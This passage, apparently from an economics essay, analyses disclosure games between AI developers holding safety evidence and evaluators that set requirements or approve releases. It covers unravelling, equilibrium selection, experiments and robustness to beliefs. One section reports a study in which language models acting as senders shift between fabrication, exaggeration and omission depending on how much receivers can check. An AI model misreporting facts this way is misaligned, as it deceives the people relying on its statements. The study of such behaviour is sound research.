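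A developer that could commit to a testing protocol before learning v would choose the one that leads to (1/4, 1/4). The result also shows that some equilibria come arbitrarily close to this outcome without such commitment, although nothing guarantees that the parties will reach one of them.

Ali and colleagues assume that types are continuously distributed, and they add three conditions:

- **The developer favours uncertainty.** Whatever the evaluator believes, as long as it has not ruled out the developer's true type, the developer gets at least as much as it would if the evaluator knew that type.
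- **Every message has a worst-case type.** This is the condition already familiar from the theory of full revelation.
- **The evaluator's response is close to continuous.** A small change in its beliefs makes only a small difference to the best payoff it can get. And if it is indifferent between several actions, some nearby belief makes it strictly prefer something close to whichever of them is best, or worst, for the developer.

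In the running example, the developer favours uncertainty because proof always leaves it with zero. The worst-case type of a message is the highest v it contains. The odd statement above illustrates the continuity condition. If its 0.9 is changed to 0.91, the evaluator strictly prefers the requirement of 0.3, and if it is changed to 0.89, the evaluator strictly prefers the requirement of 0.89.

The conditions can hold even when the evaluator has only some of the bargaining power. If a coin toss decided which side set the requirement, the developer would set it to zero whenever it won, regardless of what it had disclosed. Disclosure would matter only when the evaluator won, and then proof would still leave the developer with nothing.

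The proof has two steps. The first deals with partitions in which each type belongs to one segment, except for boundary types, which have probability zero. Each developer sends the message that names its segment, and the evaluator gives its best response to that segment. If a developer sends anything else, the evaluator believes it faces the worst-case type. By the worst-case condition, the developer then does no better than if it had proved its true type. Proving its type is no better than naming its segment, because the developer favours uncertainty. The halving partition passed this check above, and any finite partition passes it too.

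The second step deals with information structures that are not partitions. A random test might put a developer with v = 0.7 in one segment 60 per cent of the time and in another 40 per cent. A developer choosing its own messages will randomise like this only if both segments give it the same payoff, since otherwise it would always send the better message. Ali and colleagues avoid the need to randomise by cutting the types into very thin slices. Around 0.7, they assign about 60 per cent of the slices to one segment and 40 per cent to the other. Each developer now has only one of the two messages available, and the evaluator's belief after each message is nearly what it was under the random test. Before slicing, they adjust the segments slightly so that ties don't matter, and merge similar ones until a finite number remain.

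This procedure preserves only the averages. Two developers with v = 0.701 and v = 0.702 may face very different requirements because they fall in different slices. The one with the heavier requirement cannot send the other's message, since that message would be false coming from it. Safety evidence is unlikely to distinguish such fine or oddly shaped slices. Ali and colleagues note that their result depends on the sender being able to prove membership of any closed set, and suggest that an intermediary might help create such evidence. Equilibria with a few plain intervals, such as halving, need much simpler evidence than those near the bottom corners.

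### When only a few types are possible

Slicing fails if a single type has a large probability. Suppose v is 0.4 or 1 with equal probability. Without information, the evaluator demands 1, which gives it an average payoff of 0.5. Demanding 0.4, which both types can bear, would give it only 0.4.

Developers could do better under a random test that identifies one third of the high types and puts the other high types in a common segment with every low type. High types make up 40 per cent of that segment, so the evaluator is indifferent between demanding 0.4 and demanding 1. If it demands 0.4, each high type in the segment keeps 0.6, and developers average 0.2 overall. This can't happen in the disclosure game, because if the vague message brought a requirement of 0.4, every high type would send it. The evaluator would then have only its prior to go on and would demand 1. Developers therefore get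 0 in every equilibrium.

Ali and colleagues use an example of this form. They also prove that when there are many types and each is sufficiently unlikely, equilibria again come close to every achievable pair.

A developer that does not yet know its type has another option, because its test results can supply the randomness. Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, study a sender who privately designs and runs experiments, then discloses whichever results it likes to a receiver who doesn't know how many experiments it could run. They show that in the pricing problem, even with only a few types, there is an equilibrium in which the informed side gets exactly the best payoff that commitment could bring. In this equilibrium, the receiver responds to any unexpected disclosure by assuming the highest type that the evidence allows.

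The test has to allow for selective reporting. In the example with types 0.4 and 1, suppose the developer can run exactly two tests. It wants a "low" result, so it will run the same test twice and show a low result if it gets one. Suppose the test gives low types a low result every time and high types a low result about 42 per cent of the time. Two runs then produce at least one low result for two thirds of high types, which is the proportion the common segment needs. The evaluator expects the repetition and accounts for it, and it demands 0.4 when it sees a low result. Dai and colleagues found that uncertainty about hidden experiments can ruin a sender's plan. It doesn't here, because a demand for the highest possible type is always a credible response to surprising evidence.

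### What happens when a condition fails

Ali and colleagues give a counterexample for each of their conditions, keeping the other two in place.

If the developer does not favour uncertainty, unravelling can return. In one example, the developer's payoff rises with the rating at a decreasing rate, so it would prefer the assessor to learn nothing. If its payoff is the square root of the rating, a certain rating of 1/2 is worth 0.71, while full disclosure is worth 0.67 on average. Full disclosure is nonetheless the only equilibrium.

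The worst-case condition fails in a game where the evaluator chooses between two actions, light and strict. The evaluator prefers light for types below 1/2 and strict for types above. Every developer gets a payoff of 1/2 from strict. Types above 1/2 get 1 from light, and types below get 0. If the evaluator knows each developer's type, low types get 0 and high types get 1/2, so each group would like to pass for the other. Suppose every developer is meant to reveal its type, but one stays silent. If the evaluator responds with light at least half the time, high types gain by staying silent. If it responds with strict at least half the time, low types do. So no equilibrium comes close to full disclosure, which is the achievable outcome lost in this game.

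For continuity, suppose an evaluator faces one of two types and can either guess which, earning 2 if it is right, or decline to guess and earn 1. The developer gains only if the evaluator declines, which is optimal only when the evaluator thinks the types exactly equally likely. If the prior is 60 to 40, a random test could put four fifths of cases into a segment split evenly between the types, where the evaluator might decline. In the disclosure game, a message that excludes one type reveals the other, so the evaluator guesses. If silence led the evaluator to decline, every developer would stay silent, but then the evaluator would still believe the odds were 60 to 40 and would guess. The developer therefore always gets zero. This version has only two types, but Ali and colleagues note that the example extends to a continuum.

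One of Ali and colleagues' applications has no transfers, which partly answers the concern that the result might not apply to safeguards because a safeguard is not a payment. A proposer wants a policy *a* as high as possible, and a second party with an ideal level θ can veto it, which leaves the policy at zero. The second party accepts anything up to 2θ, which is as far above its ideal as zero is below. If it proves θ, the proposer asks for 2θ, and the second party ends up no better off than with no policy. This fits a developer that wants some safeguards for its own reasons and is negotiating with a standards body that wants more. The full set of achievable payoffs in this problem was unknown when Ali and colleagues wrote their 2024 version, but their theorem implies that disclosure can approximate all of it. Matthews (1989) had found that cheap talk can separate types into at most two groups.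 Ali and colleagues' January 2026 revision also lists trade in which the hidden fact affects both sides' values.

### Evaluators with few possible actions

Many evaluators can only approve or reject. Titova and Zhang study a receiver with a finite number of actions and a sender who always prefers a higher action. They find that unravelling can fail in this setting for a different reason.

Let safety be uniform on [0, 1], and let the evaluator approve any system whose expected safety is at least 0.6. If all developers reveal everything, 40 per cent get approval. But suppose every developer above 0.2 proves only that it is above 0.2. Their average safety is 0.6, so the evaluator approves them all. A developer with safety of 0.9 has nothing to gain from saying more, because approval is the best response it can get. If the evaluator gave continuous ratings instead, this developer would strongly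 prefer not to share a message with a developer at 0.3.

Titova and Zhang show that an outcome assigning each type a definite action is an equilibrium outcome exactly when no type does worse than it would by revealing itself, and each action is the evaluator's best response to the group of types that receives it. In the example, the approved group must include every type at or above 0.6 and have an average safety of at least 0.6, so the approval rate can be anything from 40 to 80 per cent.

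When the evaluator can only approve or reject, total silence is not an equilibrium. If every developer stayed silent, the evaluator would reject them all, because the average system has a safety of 0.5. A developer whose system has a safety of 0.9 would then prove it and win approval. Developers facing this evaluator therefore have a guaranteed minimum payoff, while those facing an evaluator who sets requirements do not.

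The 80 per cent is also the most that a developer could get by committing to a test in advance. Titova and Zhang show that with two actions and a continuum of types, the sender can always get its best payoff without commitment. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example needs commitment because there are only two types of defendant, and he has to choose at random which innocent ones to get convicted.

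When the evaluator has three or more actions, the developer can again benefit from being able to commit. Suppose the evaluator also awards a distinction to systems with expected safety of at least 0.9, and the threshold for a pass is lowered to 0.5. A pass is worth 1 to the developer and a distinction 1.1. A developer who could commit would reveal nothing, and every system would pass. Without commitment, developers with systems above 0.9 prove their safety and take the distinction. The remaining systems average 0.45, so they can't all pass.

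Fixed tiers would limit a requirement-setter in a similar way. Suppose it can demand only 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. A developer that proves v = 0.7 faces a requirement of 1/2, since 3/4 would make it shelve the system, and it keeps 0.2. It therefore gets at least 0.2 in every equilibrium. These guarantees average 3/32, or about 0.09, across all types, whereas a requirement-setter that can choose any level can leave developers with nothing.

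### What a right to disclose predicts

If the evaluator refuses all evidence about v, the average payoff is 1/8 for developers and 1/4 for the evaluator. If it accepts evidence, its average payoff can't fall, because it can still demand 1/2 whatever it sees, and may be up to twice as high. Developers' average payoff can be anywhere between 0 and 1/4, so knowing only that they are allowed to disclose isn't enough to predict whether they will gain or lose.

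Ali and colleagues point out the same difficulty in health insurance. In 2008 the United States barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results, partly out of concern that customers would otherwise feel compelled to reveal them. In the paper's model, customers who can disclose partially may do almost as well as under the best possible information structure. But they may also end up in an equilibrium where they have to reveal everything, and would then be better off under the ban. Ali and colleagues conclude that agencies, intermediaries and the insurers themselves could help steer people towards the better equilibria.

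Two regulators with identical rules could get different results, depending on what they expect developers to report. Suppose one expects brackets and responds to "between 1/4 and 1/2" by requiring 1/4. Its developers report brackets and keep 1/6 on average. The other expects exact figures and assumes that any developer who reports a bracket is hiding a figure at its upper end. Its developers report exact figures and keep nothing. Neither regulator has committed to a requirement in advance, and each responds optimally to the messages it receives.

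## Which of the equilibria should we expect?

A regulator who expects exact figures never sees a bracket, so it never gets evidence that could prove its suspicion of brackets wrong. This is why so many equilibria can exist.

Economists try to narrow down the equilibria with selection rules, which restrict what the evaluator may believe after an unexpected message. One of the best known, the intuitive criterion from Cho and Kreps's *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987), forbids the evaluator to suspect a type that could not have gained from the message under any reasonable response. It rules out little here. Suppose every developer is silent and faces a requirement of 1/2, and one of them unexpectedly proves that *v* is at most 0.4. The evaluator suspects that *v* is 0.4. A developer of that type gets nothing from silence and would gain if the evaluator responded with a requirement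 of 0.2, so the criterion allows the suspicion. Ali and colleagues note that all the equilibria they construct satisfy the criterion.

### A slight preference for the whole truth

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2016) proposes a more demanding rule, called truth-leaning. It assumes that telling the whole truth gives the developer a tiny advantage and always has some tiny probability. A developer that would do equally well by revealing everything or only a part therefore reveals everything, and an evaluator who receives an unexpected disclosure concludes that it came from the type of developer for which it is the whole truth.

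In their example, a professor negotiates a salary with a dean. The dean wants to pay what the professor is worth, and the professor may have letters accepting or rejecting recent papers.

| Letters the professor holds | Share of professors | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60 |
| A rejection | 25% | 30 |
| An acceptance | 20% | 102 |
| One of each | 5% | 42 |

In one equilibrium, every professor with an acceptance shows it and gets 90, the average worth of professors who have one, and everyone else gets 50. In another, no one shows anything and the dean pays everybody 60. This second equilibrium survives only because the dean would suspect a professor who unexpectedly showed an acceptance of also hiding a rejection, although only one in five professors with an acceptance has both. Truth-leaning rules out that suspicion, so the dean would have to pay 102 for the acceptance. Professors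 would then show their acceptances, and the uninformative equilibrium would collapse. Truth-leaning would also rule out an equilibrium that survived only because an assessor dismissed a passed safety test, assuming that a failed one was being hidden.

With a requirement-setter, the tie-break is the important part of the rule. When every developer stays silent and the evaluator requires 1/2, those with *v* below 1/2 shelve their systems and get nothing. They would also get nothing by proving *v*, because the evaluator would then demand exactly *v*, so even a tiny reward for the truth leads them to prove it and release. Developers above 1/2 stay silent and still face a requirement of 1/2. Developers still average 1/8, but the evaluator's average rises from 1/4 to 3/8.

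Ali and colleagues prove the general result that every truth-leaning equilibrium in the pricing problem is efficient, meaning that every system is released and the two averages sum to 1/2. But truth-leaning equilibria also come arbitrarily close to every point on that sloping edge of the payoff triangle, where the developers' average ranges from 0 to 1/4. The rule therefore doesn't determine how the gains are divided.

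Even this depends on the definition allowing the reward for truth to differ between types. If the reward were 0.01 for everyone, a developer with *v* = 0.505, who keeps only 0.005 by staying silent, would prove its type, as would every other developer up to 0.51. The evaluator would then raise the requirement for silence to 0.51, developers up to 0.52 would prove their types too, and this would continue until every type had disclosed. A smaller reward would only make the steps smaller. The same thing happens if *v* can take only finitely many values, because the lowest type in any segment keeps nothing by staying silent and would leave for any reward. In both cases only full disclosure survives, and developers get nothing beyond the reward.

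Whether to recommend rewards for openness therefore depends on the kind of evaluator. Hart and colleagues suggest that a legal system could reinforce the perceived advantages of telling the truth, and cite the English rule that a defendant's silence under questioning may count against a later defence. Such a reward helps to remove uninformative equilibria when the evaluator is an assessor. A requirement-setter that offered developers a little goodwill for complete candour might end up with everything they had to give.

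### Announcements that would be believed

Farrell's *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993) instead considers a developer who sends an unexpected message and explains which types of developer would send it. The evaluator has good reason to believe the explanation if exactly those types would gain from being believed. Farrell called the unexpected message a neologism, and an equilibrium is neologism-proof if no developer can send a credible one.

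Bertomeu and colleagues apply this test to their general model of random disclosure costs. They prove that when there are several equilibria with an assessor, only the one with the highest rating for silence, which also has the least disclosure, can be neologism-proof. Full unravelling therefore fails the test whenever an equilibrium with partial disclosure exists. In the five-grade example with a disclosure cost of 0.6, the test rules out the equilibrium in which only grade 1 is silent. Truth-leaning would not rule out either equilibrium in that example, because no developer is indifferent in either one.

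They also give a practical reason to want a rule for choosing among equilibria. In one of their numerical examples, a firm's value comes from a mixture of two distributions and disclosure costs 3. There are three equilibria, in which the market values a silent firm at about 2.9, 3.7 and 5.8. In the middle one, firms disclose more when disclosure becomes more expensive. Neologism-proofness rules out the two lower-value equilibria and leaves the one at 5.8, where a higher cost reduces disclosure. An analyst who chose the middle equilibrium as a compromise could wrongly predict that subsidizing audits reduces disclosure.

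The test can be extended by hand to the running example if developers may attach evidence to their announcements. Full disclosure fails because every developer above 1/2 could withhold its figure and say, "I am above 1/2, and everyone above 1/2 is saying this." The evaluator's best reply to that group is a requirement of 1/2, and exactly that group gains. Total silence also fails, because developers between 1/4 and 1/2 could prove their range, face a requirement of 1/4 and release. Whenever a range of types shelve their systems, some of them can make such an announcement, so neologism-proofness also leads to efficiency.

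The halving partition is neologism-proof. Any developer that would gain from a lighter requirement can bear the heavier one it already faces. The evaluator knows this, so it has no reason to ask for less. But the same reasoning holds for outcomes that are worse for developers. Suppose developers report in ten equal brackets, with the lowest bracket halved again and again. They then get about 0.05 on average, less than a third of what they get from the halving partition, and no announcement can improve on it. Neologism-proofness therefore rules out full disclosure but allows outcomes very close to it.

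These results also depend on *v* varying continuously. If *v* comes in steps, the lowest member of any announcing group gets nothing and has no positive reason to join. The evaluator then raises its requirement to the next step, where the same problem recurs. With steps, neologism-proofness rules out no equilibrium in the running example, while truth-leaning selects only full disclosure. It's hard to see why the answer should depend on whether a regulator measures capacity in hundredths or on a continuous scale, so I would not base a prediction on either rule here.

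### Coalitions of types

*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) extends the idea of a credible announcement to groups that use several messages at once, including messages already in use. It assumes that every type of developer ranks the evaluator's responses the same way, as developers do when they all want a high rating.

Under this assumption, every equilibrium has the same structure. Sort the types by payoff. Those with the highest payoff hold evidence that no other type can produce. Those with the next highest hold evidence that no type below them can produce, and so on down. A coalition breaks the equilibrium if it can promise its members some payoff *w* and meet three conditions:

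- Every member currently gets less than *w*.
- No type outside the coalition that also gets less than *w* can produce the coalition's evidence.
- Every message the coalition uses brings *w* when the evaluator correctly infers who is sending it.

Gieczewski and Titova prove that the equilibria with no such coalition are exactly those built greedily, by finding the group of types that can secure the highest payoff consistent with equilibrium, removing it, and repeating with the types that remain.

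In one of their examples, a sender can disclose or hide two facts. The first is whether its quality is high or low. The second is whether it is A or B, and the sender is hurt if the receiver learns which. All four combinations are equally likely. If every type stays silent, each gets √0.5, or about 0.71. But the high-quality types can prove that they are high without revealing A or B, which gives them 1 and leaves the low-quality types with 0. The average payoff falls to 0.5, yet this is the coalition-proof outcome, because the high-quality types do better by disclosing even though the low-quality types do worse. Similarly, a developer might prove that its system passed a test while concealing which supplier's components it uses.

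Sometimes no equilibrium passes. In another example there are three equally likely types. Type 1 can send message *a* or *b*, type 2 only *a* and type 3 only *b*. Types 1 and 3 pool on *b* and get 0.4, while type 2 gets 0. Types 1 and 2 could do better by pooling on *a*, which would give them 0.5. But then only type 3 would send *b*, which would yield 0.9, so type 1 would want to switch back. Gieczewski and Titova show that some equilibrium always passes if the payoff from merging two groups always lies between the payoffs the groups would get separately, as it does with an assessor's average rating.

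In evidence games like the professor's, every truth-leaning equilibrium is coalition-proof, and apart from coincidental ties the two rules select the same payoffs. They can select different payoffs when the evaluator can only approve or reject. One example is the evaluator who approves any system with an expected safety of at least 0.6, for whom equilibrium approval rates run from 40 to 80 per cent. Developers above 0.6 win approval whether or not they prove their exact safety, so a slight preference for the truth makes them prove it. Weaker systems can then no longer win approval by being grouped with safer ones, and the rate falls to 40 per cent. Coalition-proofness allows the whole range, because the rejected developers are all below 0.6 and no group of them can win approval alone.

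We cannot yet use coalition-proofness to choose among the equilibria for the requirement-setter. Gieczewski and Titova point out that their definition does not directly apply when payoffs depend on the type, because developers who send the same message then get different payoffs. For example, a developer with v = 0.9 and one with v = 0.6 gain very different amounts from a requirement of 1/2.

### Scepticism in the laboratory

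All these rules assume that the evaluator reasons correctly about which senders would send which messages. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption with a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete.

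Jin and colleagues also asked both sides what they expected. Senders withheld more when they expected receivers to treat silence more leniently, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders left out, in both their stated beliefs and their actions. The senders who stayed silent were therefore responding sensibly to lenient receivers, rather than simply failing to work out the theory.

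A minority of naive evaluators is enough to produce this. In the example with five grades, suppose four evaluators in ten give every silent developer a 3, while the others know which grades stay silent. If grades 1 and 2 stay silent, the informed evaluators give a silent developer 1.5. A silent developer then expects 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 2.1. A developer with grade 2 would get only 2 by proving its grade, so it stays silent.

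Jin and colleagues found that receivers were not sceptical enough of silence when they did not get repeated feedback. An evaluator of new AI systems is probably in a similar position. A restaurant inspector or a credit analyst may see hundreds of outcomes, but the AI evaluator handles few releases and may wait years to learn what a silent developer was hiding, if it ever does.

Senders can withhold information by choosing which evidence to show, as well as by staying silent. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice when senders can communicate only a limited amount. According to *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), the paper combines a model of the problem with an experiment. The setting resembles that of the evaluator who has time for three test results out of ten and has to be sceptical about the other seven.

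*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* considers a receiver who never learns to be sceptical and averages whatever it is shown. A developer facing such an evaluator alone would show only its best result. The paper instead models two advocates with opposed interests, each holding its own evidence. Each shows only the items that pull the average its way, so both use the final average as their cutoff. If both hold results spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every result shown counts equally, one shows everything above 1/2 and the other everything below, so the average is 1/2, the true mean. An outside tester with an interest in finding faults could therefore make up for some of an evaluator's naivety, provided it has comparable evidence of its own.

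### Language models as senders and receivers

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, ran a related test on five large language models. In their game, MixTalk, a sender knows several facts about a job candidate, an insurance claim or a used car and decides which to state. Each claim it makes lowers its payoff. The receiver can check some claims, which lowers its own payoff and uses up a limited budget, and then estimates all the facts. If a perfectly reliable check exposes a false claim, the sender incurs a penalty. Every sender played every receiver in the same set of episodes.

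Models that did well as senders often did poorly as receivers, and vice versa. Results depended so heavily on the opponent that the rankings were not transitive. Senders moved between fabrication, exaggeration and omission as the scope for checking changed. The game constrains senders less than disclosure with hard evidence does, since they can lie about whatever the receiver can't or doesn't check, so a receiver's errors need not come from misreading silence. MixTalk does measure scepticism about omissions, though, by how far the receiver's estimate of an unmentioned fact falls below that fact's prior mean.

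An example in the paper shows why such a measure needs care. When the sender of an insurance claim leaves out the patient's risk factors, the screening agent becomes pessimistic about them, wrongly associates the omission with severe complaints, and so assesses the claim too favourably. A sceptical receiver would instead assume whatever the sender would least like it to believe, which for an insurance claimant may be good health.

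Mahmud and colleagues also drew up a playbook from the most successful episodes and added it to the models' instructions. Receivers with the playbook were harder to persuade and scored better across all three settings. This fits the laboratory finding that feedback matters, since the playbook summarized experience the models would otherwise have lacked.

### The experiment that is missing

The receivers in Jin and colleagues' game and in MixTalk judge what is true, so their behaviour is evidence about scepticism. No published experiment appears to let the informed side disclose evidence before the other side makes a price or contract offer, so nobody has shown whether people in the developer's position would settle on silence, exact figures or brackets, or whether an evaluator would respond to a bracket with its lower end.

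The findings on scepticism still have some bearing on an evaluator that sets requirements, because the evaluator's scepticism supports every equilibrium in the running example. Suppose instead that the evaluator is not sceptical, and assumes that proof of "at most 0.6" is equally likely to come from every type up to 0.6. It then demands 0.3. If developers can prove any interval, each does best by proving that *v* is at most its true value, and each faces a requirement of *v*/2. Every system is released, and developers and the evaluator average 1/4 each. This is the corner of the triangle that is best for developers, and the evaluator gets no more than if it had refused all evidence and demanded 1/2.

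## Does disclosure survive when the evaluator's beliefs change?

So far we have assumed that the evaluator has one fixed prior, which the developer knows. Economists call a result robust if it still holds when such an assumption changes, and this one could change in three ways. The evaluator may have a different prior that the developer knows. The developer may not know what the evaluator believes. Or the evaluator's belief may change while the developer is still deciding whether to disclose.

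### A different prior

Full disclosure is an equilibrium of the running example under every prior. Once the evaluator has seen proof of *v*, its prior no longer matters, and its scepticism about unexpected messages doesn't depend on the prior either.

The halving partition remains an equilibrium too, but some developers may now shelve their systems. Suppose the evaluator comes to think high types more likely, with density 2*v* instead of the uniform density. If it demands *a* in the top segment, [1/2, 1], the developers that release make up 1 − a² of the total, so it expects a(1 − a²). This is largest at a = 1/√3, or about 0.58. Developers between 0.50 and 0.58, one in nine of those in the segment, therefore shelve their systems. The lower segments are scaled-down copies of the top one, so the same share of developers shelve their systems there.

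Narrower segments prevent this. If the lower end of each segment is 1/√3 times the upper end, an evaluator with density 2*v* demands the lower end. An evaluator with the uniform prior does too, because its preferred requirement, half the upper end, lies below the segment. Every developer then releases under either prior, but under the uniform prior the developers' average falls from 0.167 to 0.134.

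By the same calculation, developers average (1 − ρ)/(2(1 + ρ)) under the uniform prior when the ratio between the two ends is ρ.

| Lower end ÷ upper end | Developer's average, uniform prior | Steepest density under which all release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.167 | constant |
| 0.58 | 0.134 | proportional to v |
| 0.63 | 0.114 | proportional to v² |
| 0.90 | 0.026 | proportional to v³² |
| 1 (exact proof) | 0 | any |

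In this example, finer disclosure works under a wider range of beliefs but leaves the developer with a lower payoff. Disclosure can fail only if the evaluator becomes more optimistic about *v*. If the density falls as *v* rises, the halving partition still works, because a heavier requirement drives out more developers near the bottom of each segment, relative to those who stay, than it did under the uniform prior.

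Pooling can be more fragile with an evaluator who only approves or rejects. In the earlier example, all developers above 0.2 sent the same message and won approval because their average safety was exactly 0.6. A slightly more pessimistic evaluator would reject the whole group, and developers above 0.6 would leave it by proving their safety. If the density of safety were 2(1 − v), the approved group could start no lower than 0.4.

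### When the two sides disagree

The developer and the evaluator may also hold different priors and know that they do. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) study a sender who chooses a public test before anyone knows its result. In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects.

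| Benefit | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Without a test, the bureaucrat's effort is 1.7. The politician's own estimate is 1.1, so she thinks he is far too optimistic and wouldn't want a test that revealed everything. But she can gain from a test that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, effort falls to 1.5, and if it isn't, effort rises to 1.83. The politician puts the probability of the second result at 0.9, so she expects an average effort of 1.8. The bureaucrat puts it at only 0.6 and still expects 1.7.

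Alonso and Câmara prove that such a test exists for almost every pair of priors if there are at least three possible states, the receiver's action equals his expectation, and the sender's payoff varies smoothly with that action and always depends on it. But under a common prior, no test could raise average effort in this example.

The politician needs commitment to get this gain. If she already knew the benefit and could prove it, unraveling would lead to full disclosure, and the average effort she would expect under her own prior would be only 1.1. Likewise, a developer facing an assessor can exploit disagreement about the prior only if it can commit before it learns its type.

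### When the developer does not know the prior

Suppose developers' types really are uniform, but developers don't know whether the evaluator believes this or believes the density is 2*v*. With the halving partition, developers average 0.167 if the evaluator holds the uniform belief and 0.119 if it believes the density is 2*v*. With the narrower segments, they average 0.134 in both cases. An industry body choosing a reporting format for them would do best with halving if it thought the evaluator was at least 31 per cent likely to hold the uniform belief. If it cared only about the worst case, it would choose the narrower segments. A single developer can't make this choice, because a sceptical evaluator would respond to any bracket outside the usual format by assuming the highest type.

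Most research on unknown beliefs takes a worst-case approach. In these models, the sender commits to a test in advance, so the results apply only partly to disclosure.

Even a committed sender might worry that a small change in the evaluator's beliefs would make its disclosure fail. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor's investigation raises the judge's belief in guilt to exactly one half, just enough for her to convict. If her prior were 0.29 rather than 0.30, the same investigation would raise it only to 0.49, and she would never convict. A prosecutor who allowed for this in advance could flag slightly fewer innocent defendants and still expect convictions 59 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent when he knows her prior. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) studies what happens when the sender is slightly wrong about what the receiver wants. It defines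 persuasion as robust if the sender can still get close to its best payoff, and shows that it makes no difference whether the sender maximises its worst-case payoff or minimises its regret.

An evaluator may also have information of its own, such as a leak or the results of a private test. Hu and Weng (2018), in *Robust Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, show that a sender who knows nothing about the receiver's information, and prepares for the worst, should disclose everything. The receiver might already know the truth, so no test can guarantee the sender a better result than full disclosure. Full disclosure does guarantee that result, because it leaves the receiver nothing to learn elsewhere. It guarantees the prosecutor a conviction rate of 30 per cent.

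*Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2021) adds a second step. The sender has a best guess about the receiver's information but fears that the guess is wrong. The sender first finds all the tests with the highest worst-case payoff, then picks the one that does best under the guess. As *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) explains, the first step rules out messages that pool certain states, and the second is an ordinary persuasion problem within those limits. The prosecutor, for example, can never pool guilt with innocence. If he left the judge's belief at one half, a source that occasionally confirmed guilt would push her belief just below one half the rest of the time, and she would acquit.

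Preparing for the worst pushes the prosecutor to full disclosure, but it gives a developer facing a requirement-setter no reason to disclose anything. If the evaluator learns *v* from another source, this developer's payoff is zero whatever test it chose. Every test therefore has the same worst-case payoff, and the developer chooses between tests using only its best guess.

### Hedging against an unknown prior

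In *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, Kosterina (2022) considers a receiver who approves if the expected state is at least a threshold *w**. The sender knows only that the receiver's prior gives each state at least a certain probability. The sender commits to a test, and the receiver's prior then turns out to be the least favourable one possible. An earlier draft used the example of a drug company that knows only a lower limit on the regulator's confidence in a drug's safety.

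If the sender knew and shared the receiver's prior, the best test would recommend approval in every state above a cutoff and in none below it. A sender who doesn't know the prior hedges by recommending approval in more states, but with a lower probability in bad ones. In a state *w* below the threshold w*, that probability is either zero or c/(w* − w), capped at 1, where *c* is a constant. The receiver's prior might put all its unexplained weight on any one bad state, in which case the damage would be the probability of approval in that state times its shortfall, w* − w. Keeping this product at or below *c* limits the damage whichever bad state gets the weight.

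We can use the earlier example of an evaluator who approves systems with an expected safety of at least 0.6 to see how much of this a developer without commitment can copy. Suppose safety is uniformly distributed, and the evaluator puts 90 per cent of its weight on that distribution and the other 10 per cent anywhere.

| | Approval rate, known uniform prior | Guaranteed approval rate, 10% of prior unknown |
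|---|---|---|
| Committed developer | 80% | 73% |
| Developer who discloses | 80% | 70% |

The committed developer gets its 73 per cent from a random test that recommends approval for some systems with a safety as low as 0.18. Without commitment, a developer with a safety of 0.3 would always send the message for approval if it could, so the largest group that can be sure of approval is everyone above about 0.3. Slicing the types finely, which Ali and colleagues used to imitate random tests, doesn't help here because the evaluator's unexplained weight might fall on the weak slices that win approval.

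Kosterina also finds that the receiver is better off when the sender doesn't know the receiver's prior than when the sender knows it exactly. If the sender is already uncertain, more uncertainty always hurts the sender but can help or hurt the receiver. It helps the receiver whenever the sender's best test already gives every state some chance of approval. An evaluator that approves or rejects may therefore have some reason not to publish its prior, at least when developers can commit to tests.

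### Disclosure after public news

The evaluator's beliefs can also change after the developer has decided to stay silent. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011) studied a sender who chooses when to disclose evidence about a fixed fact while public news about it arrives. Bad news triggers disclosure, and the sender has a reason to wait because good news might arrive.

In a two-round version of Dye's model, for example, a system's safety *v* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, half the developers have test results, and the assessor gives a rating in each round. Between rounds, public news about the system arrives, which is good with probability *v*. Good news changes the assessor's belief about an untested system from uniform to a density of 2*v*, and bad news changes it to 2(1 − *v*).

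Silent developers received 0.41 when no news was to come. After bad news, they receive only 0.27, so all those with a result above 0.27 now disclose it. After good news, they receive about 0.60, and none of them disclose.

A developer with a result of 0.45 can foresee this. If it discloses at once, it gets 0.45 in both rounds. If it waits, it gets slightly less in the first round but has a 45 per cent chance of getting about 0.60 in the second. If the news is bad, it can still disclose and get 0.45, so it waits. When the two rounds matter equally, the first-round cutoff rises from 0.41 to 0.48. An evaluator who receives a moderately reassuring result just after an incident should therefore suspect that the developer had it before the incident.

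Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2014) model a sender who receives up to two pieces of evidence over two periods and chooses what to show and when. They found that the receiver interprets later disclosures more favourably, even though the arrival time of evidence is unrelated to the underlying value. A developer could therefore get a higher rating for the same result by showing it later.

### When safety itself changes

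In those models the underlying fact is fixed, but a deployed system may become less safe as users discover new ways to misuse it, and safer again when the developer repairs it. An old test result is then weaker evidence of how safe the system is now. Kolb and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, ask how much it matters whether evidence carries a verifiable date.

In their model, a hidden state switches at random between good and bad. At a random time, the sender privately receives one piece of evidence about the state at that moment, and it can disclose the evidence then, later or never. The sender's payoff at each moment is the receiver's belief that the current state is good, so the receiver is an assessor. Neither side can commit.

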